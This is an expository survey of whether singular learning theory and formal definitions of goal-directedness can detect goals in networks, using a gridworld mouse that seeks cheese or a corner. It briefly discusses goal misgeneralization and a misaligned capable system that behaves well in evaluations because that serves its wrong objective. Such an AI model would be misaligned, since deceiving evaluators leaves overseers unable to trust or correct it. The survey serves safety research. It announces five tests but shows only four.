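# Can singular learning theory recognize goals inside neural networks?

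## The question, and what singular learning theory measures

Singular learning theory is a mathematical account of Bayesian learning in models, including neural networks, where many different parameter settings produce the same behaviour. Sumio Watanabe has developed it over more than two decades. In recent years researchers, many of them at the organisation Timaeus, have applied it to trained networks. They measure the shape of the loss around a network's weights and use it to draw conclusions about how the network computes its outputs. It is an open question whether such measurements could ever show that a network contains a goal, or a process that searches for ways of reaching one.

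### The mouse and the cheese

A simulated mouse moves about a square grid and earns a reward when it reaches a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese is always in the top-left corner. With enough practice, the mouse takes a shortest path to the corner every time and earns the best possible score. It would earn that score whether it was seeking the cheese or only the corner. The two goals lead to different behavior only when the cheese is somewhere else.

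*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) studied this mouse in a grid of 11 by 11 open cells inside a border of walls. A neural network receives the grid as three layers of zeros and ones marking the walls, the mouse and the cheese, and it chooses to move up, down, left or right. A move into a wall leaves the mouse where it was. If the mouse reaches the cheese after T steps, its return is a discount factor raised to the power T − 1. With a discount factor of 0.98, a mouse that takes eight steps gets about 0.87, and a slower mouse gets less. A mouse that runs out of time gets nothing. The cheese can lie in any of 121 cells and the mouse can start in any of the other 120, which makes 14,520 states.

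The mixing parameter, alpha, is the probability that the program places the cheese in a random cell. Otherwise the cheese starts in the top-left corner. The cheese never moves during an episode, so at alpha = 0 the mouse only meets the 120 states with cheese in the corner. These are less than one per cent of all states, and the training score does not depend on behaviour in the other 14,400. Researchers usually express the score as regret, the gap between the best achievable expected return and the return a policy gets. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities* that at alpha = 0, any strategy that takes a shortest path to the corner has zero regret.

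The environment comes from work on goal misgeneralization, in which an agent in a new situation competently pursues an outcome that matched the intended one only in training. Evan Hubinger suggested in 2019 that a navigation task with a tell-tale location might produce it. Langosco and colleagues built such a task from an existing maze game in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They trained an agent with the cheese always in the upper right corner, then tested it with the cheese at random spots. The agent ignored the cheese and went to the corner. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah and colleagues repeated another experiment from that paper, which used CoinRun, a platform game whose coin is normally at the far right end of the level. When they moved the coin to the middle, the agent typically ran past it to the end. An agent trained with coins scattered over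 the rightmost fifth of the level learned to collect them anywhere.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines the ambiguity precisely. It distinguishes a true goal (reach the cheese) from a proxy goal (reach the corner) and calls a level "non-distinguishing" when every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true one. A level with the cheese in the corner meets this condition, because a shortest path to the corner is a shortest path to the cheese. Training on such levels therefore gives no signal against corner-seeking. The paper's version of the environment, Cheese in the Corner, is a maze with randomly placed walls. Elliott and colleagues removed the inner walls but otherwise kept the idea.

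A trained network need not be purely corner-seeking or purely cheese-seeking. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini and colleagues examined one of Langosco's networks, which had been trained with the cheese anywhere in a five-by-five region at the top right. In some test mazes the network went to the corner and ignored the cheese, and in others it went to the cheese. Any method for recognizing this network's goal has to account for both behaviors.

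All of these verdicts are based on behaviour. Elliott and colleagues write that a mouse trained at alpha = 0 "will learn to desire only the top left corner" because of where such a mouse goes when someone moves the cheese. This is a good test in the gridworld, where a computer can run through all 14,520 states, but nobody can test a large language model in every situation it might face in the world. A measurement on the weights that could distinguish the two kinds of mouse without moving the cheese would therefore be very useful.

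### Weights, loss and the local posterior

A network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. A network with d weights corresponds to a point in d-dimensional space. The loss, which is the average penalty for the network's errors on the training data, gives each point a height. For an agent such as the mouse, regret replaces the loss. Training moves the network downhill until it settles at a low point, usually written w*.

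Classical statistics describes the region around w* using two assumptions. The first is that each setting of the parameters gives a different model. The second is that the Fisher information matrix, which records how strongly the model's predictions respond to small parameter changes in each direction, is positive definite, so small changes in every direction affect the predictions. Models that meet both conditions are called regular. Near a minimum, their loss looks like a bowl, and with more data the Bayesian posterior (the distribution over parameters given the data) tightens into a bell curve around a single point.

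Neural networks break both assumptions, and statisticians call such models singular. For example, suppose a network multiplies its input x by two weights, w1 and w2, so that its output is w1·w2·x. Doubling w1 and halving w2 leaves the output unchanged. If the correct output is always zero, the network is right whenever w1 = 0 or w2 = 0. These best settings form two crossing lines, and the loss does not form a bowl around the point where they meet. In a large network, whole surfaces of weight settings can compute the same function. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) describes a model as more singular the more ways there are to vary its weights without changing what it computes.

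To study the surroundings of one particular trained network, Lau and colleagues use a local posterior. This is a probability distribution over weights near w*:

p(w) ∝ exp( −nβL(w) − (γ/2)·‖w − w*‖² )

Here L(w) is the loss and n is the number of training examples. The inverse temperature β sets how sharply probability falls as loss rises, and γ sets how tightly the distribution concentrates around w*. No one can calculate this distribution exactly for a real network, so researchers sample from it with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which takes ordinary training steps and adds random noise to each. The weights move around w*, going further in directions where the loss barely rises, and researchers average over the sampled weights to estimate averages over the distribution.

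### The learning coefficient

The central quantity of the theory is the learning coefficient. It measures how fast the volume of nearly-as-good weights shrinks as one becomes stricter about "nearly". Fix a small ball around w* in which no point has lower loss than w*. Choose a tolerance ε, and let V(ε) be the volume of the points in the ball whose loss exceeds the loss at w* by less than ε. Watanabe found the general form of this volume for small ε, and Lau and colleagues adapted it to the neighbourhood of a single point:

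V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and c is a constant. The multiplicity m is a whole number that adds a slowly varying logarithmic factor when it is larger than 1.

For the loss w1² + w2², the points within tolerance ε form a disk of radius √ε, whose area is πε. The exponent of ε is 1, so λ = 1. This is the regular case, in which λ always equals half the number of weights. The steeper loss 100w1² + 100w2² makes the disk's area a hundred times smaller at every tolerance but leaves the exponent at 1. The learning coefficient therefore differs from sharpness or curvature.

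The two-weight network above has the loss w1²·w2² when its correct output is zero and its inputs have an average square of 1. The square in which both weights lie between −1 and 1 is easier to work with than a ball and gives the same exponent. In this square, the points within tolerance are those where the product of the two weights, ignoring signs, is below √ε. They form a cross that thins towards its tips, with an area of 4√ε·(1 + ½·log(1/ε)). The power of ε is now 1/2, so λ = 1/2, and the logarithm shows that m = 2. Lau and colleagues also give the loss w1²·w2⁴, which is flatter still along one direction and has λ = 1/4.

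| Loss | Area at ε = 0.01 | Area at ε = 0.0001 | Learning coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1² + w2² | 0.031 | 0.00031 | 1 |
| w1²·w2² | 1.32 | 0.22 | 1/2 |
| w1²·w2⁴ | 2.13 | 0.76 | 1/4 |

Tightening the tolerance a hundredfold leaves the bowl with 1 per cent of its area and the cross with about a sixth. All three losses have two weights, so they would be equally complex if we measured complexity by counting parameters.

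A lower coefficient means a simpler solution, which Lau and colleagues explain in terms of information. When m = 1, λ is roughly the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights precisely enough to halve an already small error. A solution that tolerates a lot of imprecision takes few bits to specify. They also prove that λ stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates near w*, which is desirable because a measure of the solution shouldn't depend on how the solution is written. However, λ does depend on the data, because changing what the network has to predict, or how often each kind of example occurs, may change the shape of the loss surface around the same weights.

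Researchers estimate λ by sampling weights from the local posterior. They average the loss over the samples, subtract the loss at w*, and multiply by nβ, with β usually set to 1/log n. The estimate is low if disturbing the weights hardly raises the loss.

### The free energy formula

The learning coefficient matters to learning because of a result about where the Bayesian posterior puts its probability. Suppose a region U of weight space surrounds a local minimum w*. The free energy of the region, F(U), is the negative logarithm of its total weight in the posterior before normalization, so that a region with lower free energy holds more of the probability. For n examples,

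F(U) ≈ n·L(w*) + λ·log n

with smaller terms left out. The term n·L(w*) charges the region for its errors, once per example. The term λ·log n charges it for complexity, and this charge grows much more slowly. With little data a simple solution that makes some errors can hold most of the probability. With more data the error charge overtakes the complexity charge and the probability moves to the more accurate solution, often abruptly, because free energy enters the posterior through an exponential.

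For example, suppose one solution has a loss of 0.51 and a learning coefficient of 20, and another has a loss of 0.50 and a coefficient of 30. At a thousand examples, their free energies are about 648 and 707, so the first, simpler solution has nearly all the probability. At a hundred thousand, they are about 51,230 and 50,345, and the simpler solution has almost none. The switch happens at roughly 9,100 examples, where n/log n equals the difference in coefficients divided by the difference in losses, here 1,000.

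Elliott and colleagues proved, in the stagewise paper, that the formula carries over to reinforcement learning, with regret in place of loss and complete episodes in place of examples. Their proof requires a condition that holds in a deterministic grid like the mouse's as long as the network can represent an optimal policy. At alpha = 0, the corner-seeking and cheese-seeking policies both have zero regret, so the error terms cancel, and to leading order the solution with the lower learning coefficient has more posterior probability at any amount of data. When alpha is above zero, corner-seeking incurs some regret on every batch of episodes. That regret grows with n, while the complexity term grows only with log n, so with enough data the posterior always favours cheese-seeking.

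The formula describes an idealized Bayesian learner. Ordinary training follows one path through weight space and never computes a posterior, and Elliott and colleagues say that nobody has yet worked out exactly how it relates to Bayesian learning. They use the theory to come up with predictions about training, then test them by experiment. This is a weaker use of the theory than deriving the predictions from it.

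A component learning coefficient is the learning coefficient when only one part of the network, such as a layer, may vary. It indicates how much complexity that part contributes. A susceptibility is how much the average of a chosen quantity over the local posterior changes when the training data or task changes slightly. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) compares it to magnetic susceptibility in physics, the change in a material's magnetization in response to a magnetic field. *Structural Inference* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) applies susceptibilities to small language models. A stage is a stretch of training in which behaviour stays roughly constant, bounded by rapid changes. Papers in this field often call this a "phase".

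### Structure, generalization and goals

*You Are What You Eat*, a position paper by Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), makes the fullest case for applying these measurements to safety. It begins with Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that we had better be sure "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". The paper argues that training data shape a network's internal structure, which in turn determines how the network generalizes, meaning what it does in situations outside its training. The geometry of the loss links the data to the structure. The data fix the loss surface, training moves across that surface, and the structure of the finished network reflects where training ended up.

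The argument starts from underspecification. Many weight settings fit the same training data equally well, but some compute their answers in different ways and so behave differently on new inputs. Testing a network on data like its training data cannot tell them apart, as with the mouse at alpha = 0. The paper notes that most current alignment methods, including fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning from human feedback, work by changing what a network trains on. It argues that these methods affect structure only indirectly, through links that nobody understands well.

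Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues add a reason to expect trouble even when the data are good. Suppose the intended behaviour is the unique best solution but is complicated, as behaviour faithful to human values might well be. The free energy formula implies that a simple but misaligned solution can hold most of the posterior until n is large enough. They cite an experiment by Carroll and colleagues as evidence that real training behaves this way. In it, small transformers, the type of network behind language models, first approached a solution with a low estimated learning coefficient and later moved to one with a higher coefficient. But the simpler solution generalized, while the more complex one had memorized its training tasks. The experiment therefore supports the claim that training reaches simpler solutions first, but not the idea that simple solutions are the dangerous ones. Identifying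 which of two solutions is misaligned requires some other source of information.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues consider two objections. The first is that alignment may not need such theory, since machine learning has come so far by trial and error. They answer that engineers also built steam engines by tinkering, until higher pressures caused fatal accidents and thermodynamics became necessary. The second is that networks may be too complicated for anyone to understand well enough. They grant that this is quite plausible, but reply that interpretability research has already found more order inside networks than sceptics expected, and that other problems that once looked hopeless have been solved.

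If the thesis is right, there is a quick argument that "structure" must include goals. A cheese-seeking mouse and a corner-seeking mouse behave differently once the cheese moves, so their weights differ. If every difference in generalization comes from a difference in internal structure, their internal structures differ too. In the susceptibilities paper, Elliott and colleagues state that the local geometry of the regret landscape encodes the agent's internal structure. If both claims hold, the geometry should carry some trace of the mouse's goal.

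The argument shows a difference in structure, which need not be a difference in goals. Two image classifiers can also agree on their training pictures and disagree on new ones because one relies on shape and the other on texture. They differ in structure, but no one would say that they differ in their goals. When two networks behave differently, the structural difference behind it could reflect a goal, a fixed habit of moving up and left, or a patchwork of rules. *You Are What You Eat* mostly gives circuits for particular tasks and representations of particular concepts as examples of structure, and it describes learned programs as likely to resemble "ensembles of partial programs and heuristics". It mentions goal misgeneralization as a further challenge that reinforcement learning poses, but doesn't claim that the theory already handles it.

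The mathematics of singular learning theory does not define a goal either. The learning coefficient is a number defined by a loss function and a point in weight space. The free energy formula adds a sample size and, in its smaller terms, a prior. None of these definitions includes goals, plans, beliefs or preferences. The version for reinforcement learning includes a reward, since regret depends on one, but it is the designer's reward and is the same for both mice. Watanabe has warned, in a passage that Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues quote, that inspecting a parameter in a singular model cannot show whether the model has learned what its designer intended, because the parameter's role is not unique. His warning concerns reading individual weights, and a measurement of the region around them might do better. Anyone who offers such a measurement as evidence that the mouse seeks cheese still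 needs a definition of a goal from outside the theory, and a reason to think the measurement would have been different for a mouse that seeks the corner.

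## Formal definitions of goal-directedness and the tests they imply

Singular learning theory does not define what a goal is, so the definition has to come from elsewhere, and there are several. Many of them build on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between different ways of explaining what a system does. From the physical stance, we predict its behaviour from the laws of physics and the way it is built. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent and predict that it will do whatever serves its desires, given its beliefs. On Dennett's view, we are justified in attributing a goal to something when this helps us predict its behaviour. Researchers have formalized this idea in different ways, and they disagree about whether good predictions are enough to justify attributing a goal.

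### Predicting the mouse better than chance

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) for a policy, which is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation. A utility function U, which assigns a number to each outcome, represents the goal. A policy is goal-directed towards U to the extent that one can predict its actions by assuming it is optimizing U.

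Such predictions require a model of how something pursuing U would behave, and the model should cover clumsy pursuers as well as perfect ones. For every average utility that some policy could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues take the policy that achieves exactly that average and is otherwise as random as possible. This avoids assuming anything about the behaviour that the goal doesn't require. These policies form a set, written Π(U) here. Definition 3.2 of the paper scores a policy π by the member of the set that predicts it best:

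MEG(π) = max over π′ in Π(U) of E[ Σ ( log π′(D | Pa) − log(1/k) ) ]

The sum runs over the policy's decisions. D is the action taken at a decision, Pa is the information available when it is taken, and k is the number of possible actions. The first logarithm measures how well π′ predicts the action, and the second measures how well a uniform random guess would. E is the average over the situations and actions that arise when following π. The score is in nats if the logarithms are natural.

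For a single decision, every policy in the set chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β × the action's expected utility), where β represents rationality. When β is zero, the policy is random. At large positive values it nearly always takes the best action, and at large negative values it nearly always takes the worst.

Suppose a mouse has four possible moves, one of which reaches the cheese. That move is worth 1 and the other three are worth 0, so every policy in the set takes the cheese move with some probability q and each of the others with probability (1 − q)/3. If the mouse takes the cheese move 70 per cent of the time and each other move 10 per cent of the time, the best match is q = 0.7, which corresponds to β = ln 7, or about 1.95. The average log-probability of the mouse's moves under this policy is 0.7·ln 0.7 + 0.3·ln 0.1 = −0.94. Under a uniformly random policy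 it is ln(1/4) = −1.39. The score is the difference, 0.45.

| The mouse's behaviour | Average log-probability under the best match | MEG (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the cheese move | 0 | ln 4 = 1.39 |
| Takes it 70% of the time, each other move 10% | −0.94 | 0.45 |
| Moves at random | −1.39 | 0 |
| Always avoids the cheese | −1.10 | 0.29 |

The mouse in the last row never reaches the cheese, but it still gets a positive score, since ruling out a quarter of its options makes it easier to predict than a random mouse. In the paper's example, where the mouse can only go left or right, always going away from the cheese scores 0.69, the same as always reaching it. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because they want to measure how unlikely it is that a policy's result came about by accident. They add that anyone who dislikes this can give a negative sign to the scores of policies that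 do worse than chance.

The score provably has some desirable properties. Rescaling the utility function or adding a constant to it does not change the score. The score is zero for a random policy and for any goal that the decisions cannot affect, and it is highest when the policy always takes the unique best action.

However, the score cannot distinguish the corner-seeking mouse from the cheese-seeking one as long as the cheese stays in the corner. Let the four moves lead to four cells, one of them the corner, and let the mouse see where the cheese is. If the cheese is always in the corner, both mice always take the corner move. Each scores 1.39 for the goal of reaching the cheese and 1.39 for the goal of reaching the corner. If the cheese is equally likely to be in any of the four cells, the scores come apart:

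| | Score for the cheese | Score for the corner |
|---|---|---|
| Corner-seeking mouse | 0 | 1.39 |
| Cheese-seeking mouse | 1.39 | 0 |

The corner-seeking mouse now reaches the cheese a quarter of the time, the same rate as chance. If the cheese moves to a random cell only one time in ten, the same mouse reaches it 92.5 per cent of the time and scores 1.04 for the cheese. The full grid at alpha = 0 behaves like the first case, because the two utility functions then reward the same episodes.

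When nobody knows what goal a system might have, MacDermott and colleagues compute the score for many utility functions and take the highest. The result depends heavily on which variables the utility functions may refer to. Any deterministic policy is perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions, because there is always a utility function that rewards exactly what the policy does. Measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces would therefore tell us little. Leaving out the variable that the system's goal depends on makes the score misleadingly low.

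They tried both versions in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid where an agent has to get from the top left to the top right without falling off a cliff along the top row. Wind sometimes pushes the agent an extra square towards the cliff. As they mixed more random moves into the policy, both scores fell towards zero. They then made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four. An optimal policy now scored lower on the official goal, since doing well at an easy task is weaker evidence of goal-directedness. But its score over all the utility functions stayed high, because the policy headed for the nearest goal squares, as if pursuing a narrower goal. As with the mouse, the utility function that best explains the behaviour need not be the one in the designer's reward.

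One of their theorems sharpens the problem. If an intermediate variable accounts for all the dependence between a policy's decisions and a later outcome, the policy must score at least as high for that variable as for the outcome, provided any utility function over each is allowed. When the cheese never moves, the mouse's position determines whether it gets the cheese. A mouse that wants cheese must therefore score at least as high for its position as for getting the cheese.

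### Agents, devices and consistent errors

A prediction that beats chance may still lose to a prediction that doesn't mention goals at all. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, set up this competition. A "device" explanation gives a rule from inputs to outputs. An "agent" explanation names a function that the system optimizes. Each explanation assigns a probability to the actions that the system took. If Mₐ is the weighted average of these probabilities over all the agent explanations and M_d is the average over all the device explanations, and if the two kinds start with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

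P(agent | actions) = Mₐ / (Mₐ + M_d)

In the experiments, a triangle moved around a gridworld with walls and four coloured balloons. The agent explanations assumed that it was heading for one of the balloons, with occasional mistakes. The device explanations assumed that it chose each move based on its previous move and the kind of cell in front of it, which allows about 10¹⁴ deterministic rules. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent explanation was more than 900 times as probable as the device explanation. When it ran in circles or turned at each wall, the device explanation was far more probable. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough, still counted as an agent because the balloon was so hard to reach.

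Orseau and colleagues allow a system to count as an agent without containing a goal. Their example is AlphaGo's policy network, which can play Go at a high level without search. A mechanical description of it would be mostly a long list of weights, while "it wants to win at the game of go" is short and predicts a lot. They also treat whether a system is an agent as relative to an observer. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "start heating when it's cold" and "keep the room near this temperature" are about equally simple. The corner-seeking mouse in an open grid is probably another, since "go to the top-left corner" and "go up until you hit a wall, then go left" are both short descriptions.

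*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) takes this relativity further and argues that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. On this view, a score such as MEG only describes how well a formal model fits a system, and accounts based on internal mechanisms also have trouble separating goal-directed systems from others. This is a good objection to the scores, because MEG changes with the choice of variables and the odds in *Agents and Devices* change with the choice of prior. It is weaker against claims about interventions. If someone edits a network and the mouse then goes to a different cell, that result holds no matter how we model the mouse.

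In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured how consistent language models' errors are. They divided the errors into bias, which is the same on every attempt, and variance, which differs between attempts, and defined incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance. A system that systematically pursues the wrong goal should score near 0, and one that fails at random should score near 1. They tested reasoning models from the summer of 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, on science questions, coding tasks and safety evaluations. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors were. Larger models made more coherent errors on easy tasks but not on hard ones.

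A corner-seeking mouse misses the cheese the same way every time, so its incoherence would be 0. A mouse with a fixed habit of moving up and left would also have an incoherence of 0. Low incoherence is therefore compatible with a wrong goal but does not identify one. The measurement also requires a known correct answer, and Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that this limits what researchers can learn from it about hidden objectives.

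### Adapting when actions have different effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as something that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. The paper criticizes definitions that consider only what a system actually does, including the one in *Agents and Devices*, using the example of a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock is optimal for stopping the water, but nobody thinks it is trying to stop it. It doesn't meet the paper's definition because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

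Their example also involves a mouse and cheese. The mouse stands in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The squares are icy, so it moves in the direction it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left gets it with probability 0.30. These two probabilities swap if the cheese is on the left with probability 0.9, or if the ice gets so bad that the mouse slips the wrong way with probability 0.75. In either case, a mouse that wants cheese and has had enough practice to learn about the change will start going left.

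The formal version uses two kinds of variable. Ordinary variables describe what happens in one episode, including the mouse's move, its position, and whether it gets the cheese. Mechanism variables describe how each ordinary variable depends on its causes. Examples are how slippery the ice is, where the cheese tends to be, and the mouse's decision rule. An experimenter changes one mechanism, holds all the others except the decision rule fixed, and sees whether the decision rule changes in response.

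The same experiments can separate ends from means. Suppose the experimenter removes the link between the mouse's position and whether it gets cheese. If the mouse then stops adjusting to how slippery the ice is, its position mattered only as a way of getting cheese. Kenton and colleagues call a variable "terminal" if the response to it persists when such a link is removed. In principle, this would distinguish the two mice of the running example, because only the corner-seeking mouse would still have a reason to adjust to the ice.

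Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure correctly identifies decisions and goals under strong assumptions, including that every agent responds optimally to every change and never switches between equally good policies without a reason. Without such assumptions, it may find agents that aren't there. MacDermott and colleagues add that someone has to decide by hand which variables are mechanisms, and that the procedure gives only a yes-or-no answer.

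A bigger difficulty for neural networks is that Kenton and colleagues count the training process as an agent, but generally not the trained policy. If a thermostat's heater suddenly began to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. Its designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would do this, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. A trained policy's weights no longer change, so in general it can't adapt either.

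There are two ways to apply the idea to a trained mouse. One is to retrain it in a changed world, but this mainly tests the training process. The other is to make a change that the network can detect, such as placing a wall across the usual route. However, the mouse trained without any inner walls, so it might get stuck for lack of practice even if it has a goal.

### Redirecting a system to a new target

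Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimizing system as a whole physical system that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from a much wider range of starting points, and keeps doing so when disturbed. A program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent is an example. If someone overwrites its estimate while it is running, the program still arrives at the same answer. A team building a house is another example, since the builders will replace a wall that somebody removes overnight.

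A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley also meets the definition, so it alone is too broad to pick out goals. Flint adds several ways in which optimizing systems differ. One is retargetability, which is whether a tiny change can give the system a different target while it remains an optimizing system. A robot that carries a vase to a certain spot is highly retargetable, because changing a few memory registers makes it carry the vase somewhere else. Sending the ball somewhere else would require reshaping the valley. A tree is in between, since changing the shape of its leaves would require editing the genetic code in all its cells at once.

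An informal proposal in an online forum applies this to neural networks. It defines a goal as the smallest set of parameters that would have to change for the network to optimize something meaningfully different, with no loss of capability. The set would be small in a network with a neatly separated goal and would include most of the parameters in a network that works like a lookup table, so its size also indicates how much of an optimizer the network is. One reply was that counting neurons or weights may be the wrong way to measure the size of a change, since a simple change, such as a low-rank edit, can slightly alter a whole matrix of weights.

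The proposal can also count a change in belief as a change in goal. Suppose someone edits a cheese-seeking network so that it registers cheese in the bottom-right cell, wherever the cheese really is. The mouse will go there by a shortest path, so the edit has redirected it and left its competence intact. But we would more naturally say that the edit changed the mouse's belief about where the cheese is, and that its goal is the same as before. A successful redirection shows that the edited parameters help determine where the mouse goes. We would need further experiments before calling them a goal, such as checking whether the mouse still responds to the cheese in other ways.

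Chiappetta and Mahari's Functional Intentionality Test, described in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), grades AI systems partly on whether they keep a stable goal when the situation is ambiguous or when an adversary tries to redirect them. This criterion is compatible with retargetability because the two concern different routes of influence. A delivery robot can ignore bystanders who tell it to go elsewhere and still change its destination when an engineer rewrites a register.

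### The same behaviour from different mechanisms

A programmer could make the mouse seek cheese in at least three ways. The first program is a table that lists the right move for each of the 14,520 states. There are four possible moves, so each entry takes only two bits and the whole table takes less than four kilobytes. The second program compares positions. It moves the mouse up if the cheese is higher, down if the cheese is lower, and otherwise sideways towards the cheese. The third program is a planner, which predicts where possible moves lead and picks one that starts a shortest route.

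If the planner breaks ties in favour of vertical moves, and the table contains the same choices, all three programs make the same move in every state, so they have the same policy. MEG and the odds in *Agents and Devices* depend only on the policy and the environment, so each gives all three programs the same score. Only the planner performs search, which means generating candidate actions, evaluating them and selecting among them. A high score for goal-directedness therefore doesn't show that a program performs search. The task doesn't require search either, because comparing positions is enough in a grid without inner walls.

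If new walls were added, the planner could go around them if its predictions take walls into account. The comparison rule would get stuck, and the table would have no rows for the new states. But someone could always write a larger table that includes those states, so no finite set of behavioural tests rules out every table.

The agent structure problem is the general question of whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like structure. According to the web page *Agent structure problem*, Scott Garrabrant wrote a short post about the idea in 2019, and it became popular when John Wentworth offered a bounty for progress. Wentworth's *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022) discusses a conjecture that a system that robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small range of states very probably has an internal model of the world and a search process. Under the conjecture, this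 probability approaches 1 as the system gets larger or more powerful. Wentworth uses "search process" to mean a mostly separate part of the system that interacts with the rest in limited ways. It need not list every possible action.

*Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, which came out of a research camp in 2024, goes further towards a mathematical statement. Its working hypothesis is that an agent has a model of the world, a planning module that proposes actions, and a representation of its values that selects among the predicted outcomes. It proposes taking all policies, running them in many environments, and discarding those that perform badly. Lookup tables survive this filter, because a table could match any policy that performs well. A second filter therefore removes policies whose descriptions are too long. A table needs a row for every sequence of observations,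 and the number of sequences grows exponentially with time, so over long periods a table needs a far longer description than a program that computes its actions. The hope is that the remaining policies become more agent-like as the running time and required performance increase and the permitted description length decreases.

The variety of environments matters too. If they are all mazes without loops, a policy can always get out by following the left-hand wall, which takes no model, plan or goal. The open grid has the same weakness. It has only 14,520 states and the task is easy, so even a strict limit on length would still allow the comparison rule, which is probably the shortest program of the three. The formalization leaves "structure" and several other terms undefined, and by its own account it is not yet a conjecture, because it contains no statement precise enough to prove or disprove.

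An agent's world model and its planning may also not be separate parts. In the discussion under Wentworth's post, a commenter described an agent that repeatedly improves a plan by checking it against sampled models of the world. It never stores a best model, or even a probability distribution over models. Given enough time, it should reach the same plan as an agent that first forms an explicit model and then plans. Someone with only the machine code might find it very hard to separate the modelling from the planning. The commenter conceded that this agent generally needs more computation and that the most efficient version might have to keep the two apart, though nobody has shown this. Researchers looking for learned search inside networks therefore can't assume that it will be a separate module.

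### From desires to algorithms

Even complete knowledge of a network's algorithm might leave its goal unclear. *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* distinguishes intentional descriptions, which attribute beliefs, desires and plans to a system, from algorithmic descriptions, which explain how it carries out its computations. Interpretability researchers work mostly at the algorithmic level, while many safety claims, such as "this model is trying to deceive its users", are intentional. The essay is about deception, but claims about goals, such as "this mouse wants cheese", raise the same problem.

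In the easiest case, one internal variable would match one intentional state. For example, some language models have a direction in their activations that reliably triggers a refusal, and one can treat this direction as the model's decision to refuse. But a goal might consist of several simpler states, each with its own variable, or the network might have several overlapping mechanisms for the same goal and use different ones in different situations. In either case, an experimenter who changed one variable might see little effect and wrongly conclude that there was no goal.

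The hardest case is a state that exists only tacitly. A chess program that searches through a tree of moves may prefer one move to another, but this preference results from the search as a whole and isn't stored in any part of the algorithm in advance. The essay borrows an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, whose visitor to Oxford sees the colleges, libraries and offices and then asks where the university is. Looking for the goal of some networks at a particular place in the weights could be the same kind of mistake. A measurement that covers the whole network, such as a learning coefficient, doesn't assume a particular place, though it would still have to distinguish one goal from another.

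Recent work on language models mostly looks for explicit representations of goals. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) examines models carrying out multi-step coding tasks and looks for an abstract internal encoding of the next sub-goal, meaning one that does not simply duplicate the model's predictions of the next piece of text. Without this requirement, any variable that predicts what the model will write could count as a goal. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes tests based on interventions to separate systems that only appear to have goals from those with mechanisms that store and stabilize information about their goals.

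*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives a practical reason to look for evidence of goals inside the network. A capable system with the wrong objective may behave well because good behaviour is useful to it, so success in evaluations becomes weaker evidence of good aims as systems become more capable. MacDermott and colleagues also hope to combine the two approaches by computing MEG for utility functions that take a network's hidden states as input.

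### Five tests for a claimed goal

Together, these definitions suggest five tests for any claim to have found a goal in a network. Below, "structure" means a set of weights, a pattern of activations or a measurement of the loss surface, whichever the claim concerns.

1. The outcome test: the structure says which outcome the agent pursues. Given the measurements from a mouse whose behaviour they haven't seen, researchers should be able to say whether it seeks the corner or the cheese. It isn't enough to find that the two networks differ, or that one of them is strongly goal-directed towards something. MEG makes the requirement explicit, since every score belongs to a particular utility function or set of variables.

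2. The adaptation test: behaviour adapts when the effects of actions change. This comes from *Discovering Agents*, and it is the test most likely to separate a planner from a table or a fixed habit. For a network whose weights no longer change, the new effects have to be detectable in its input, and its training should have given it some practice with changes of that kind. Adaptation after retraining is evidence about the training process.

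3. The redirection test: altering the structure redirects the agent and leaves its competence intact. An edited mouse should travel to the new target by paths about as short as those it took before. If it only wanders or stops, the edit has damaged it. Experimenters also have to rule out the possibility that they changed the network's information about where things are. Because a goal may be redundant or tacit, failure here is not proof that the agent has no goal.

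4. The persistence test: the pursuit continues outside training. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that a true goal should go on predicting behaviour when the situation changes, while a spurious one may fit only the situations in which someone measured it. For a mouse trained at alpha = 0, this means moving the cheese and starting the mouse in unfamiliar places. If the claim is that the mouse seeks the corner, it should keep going to the corner when its usual route is blocked and another is open.

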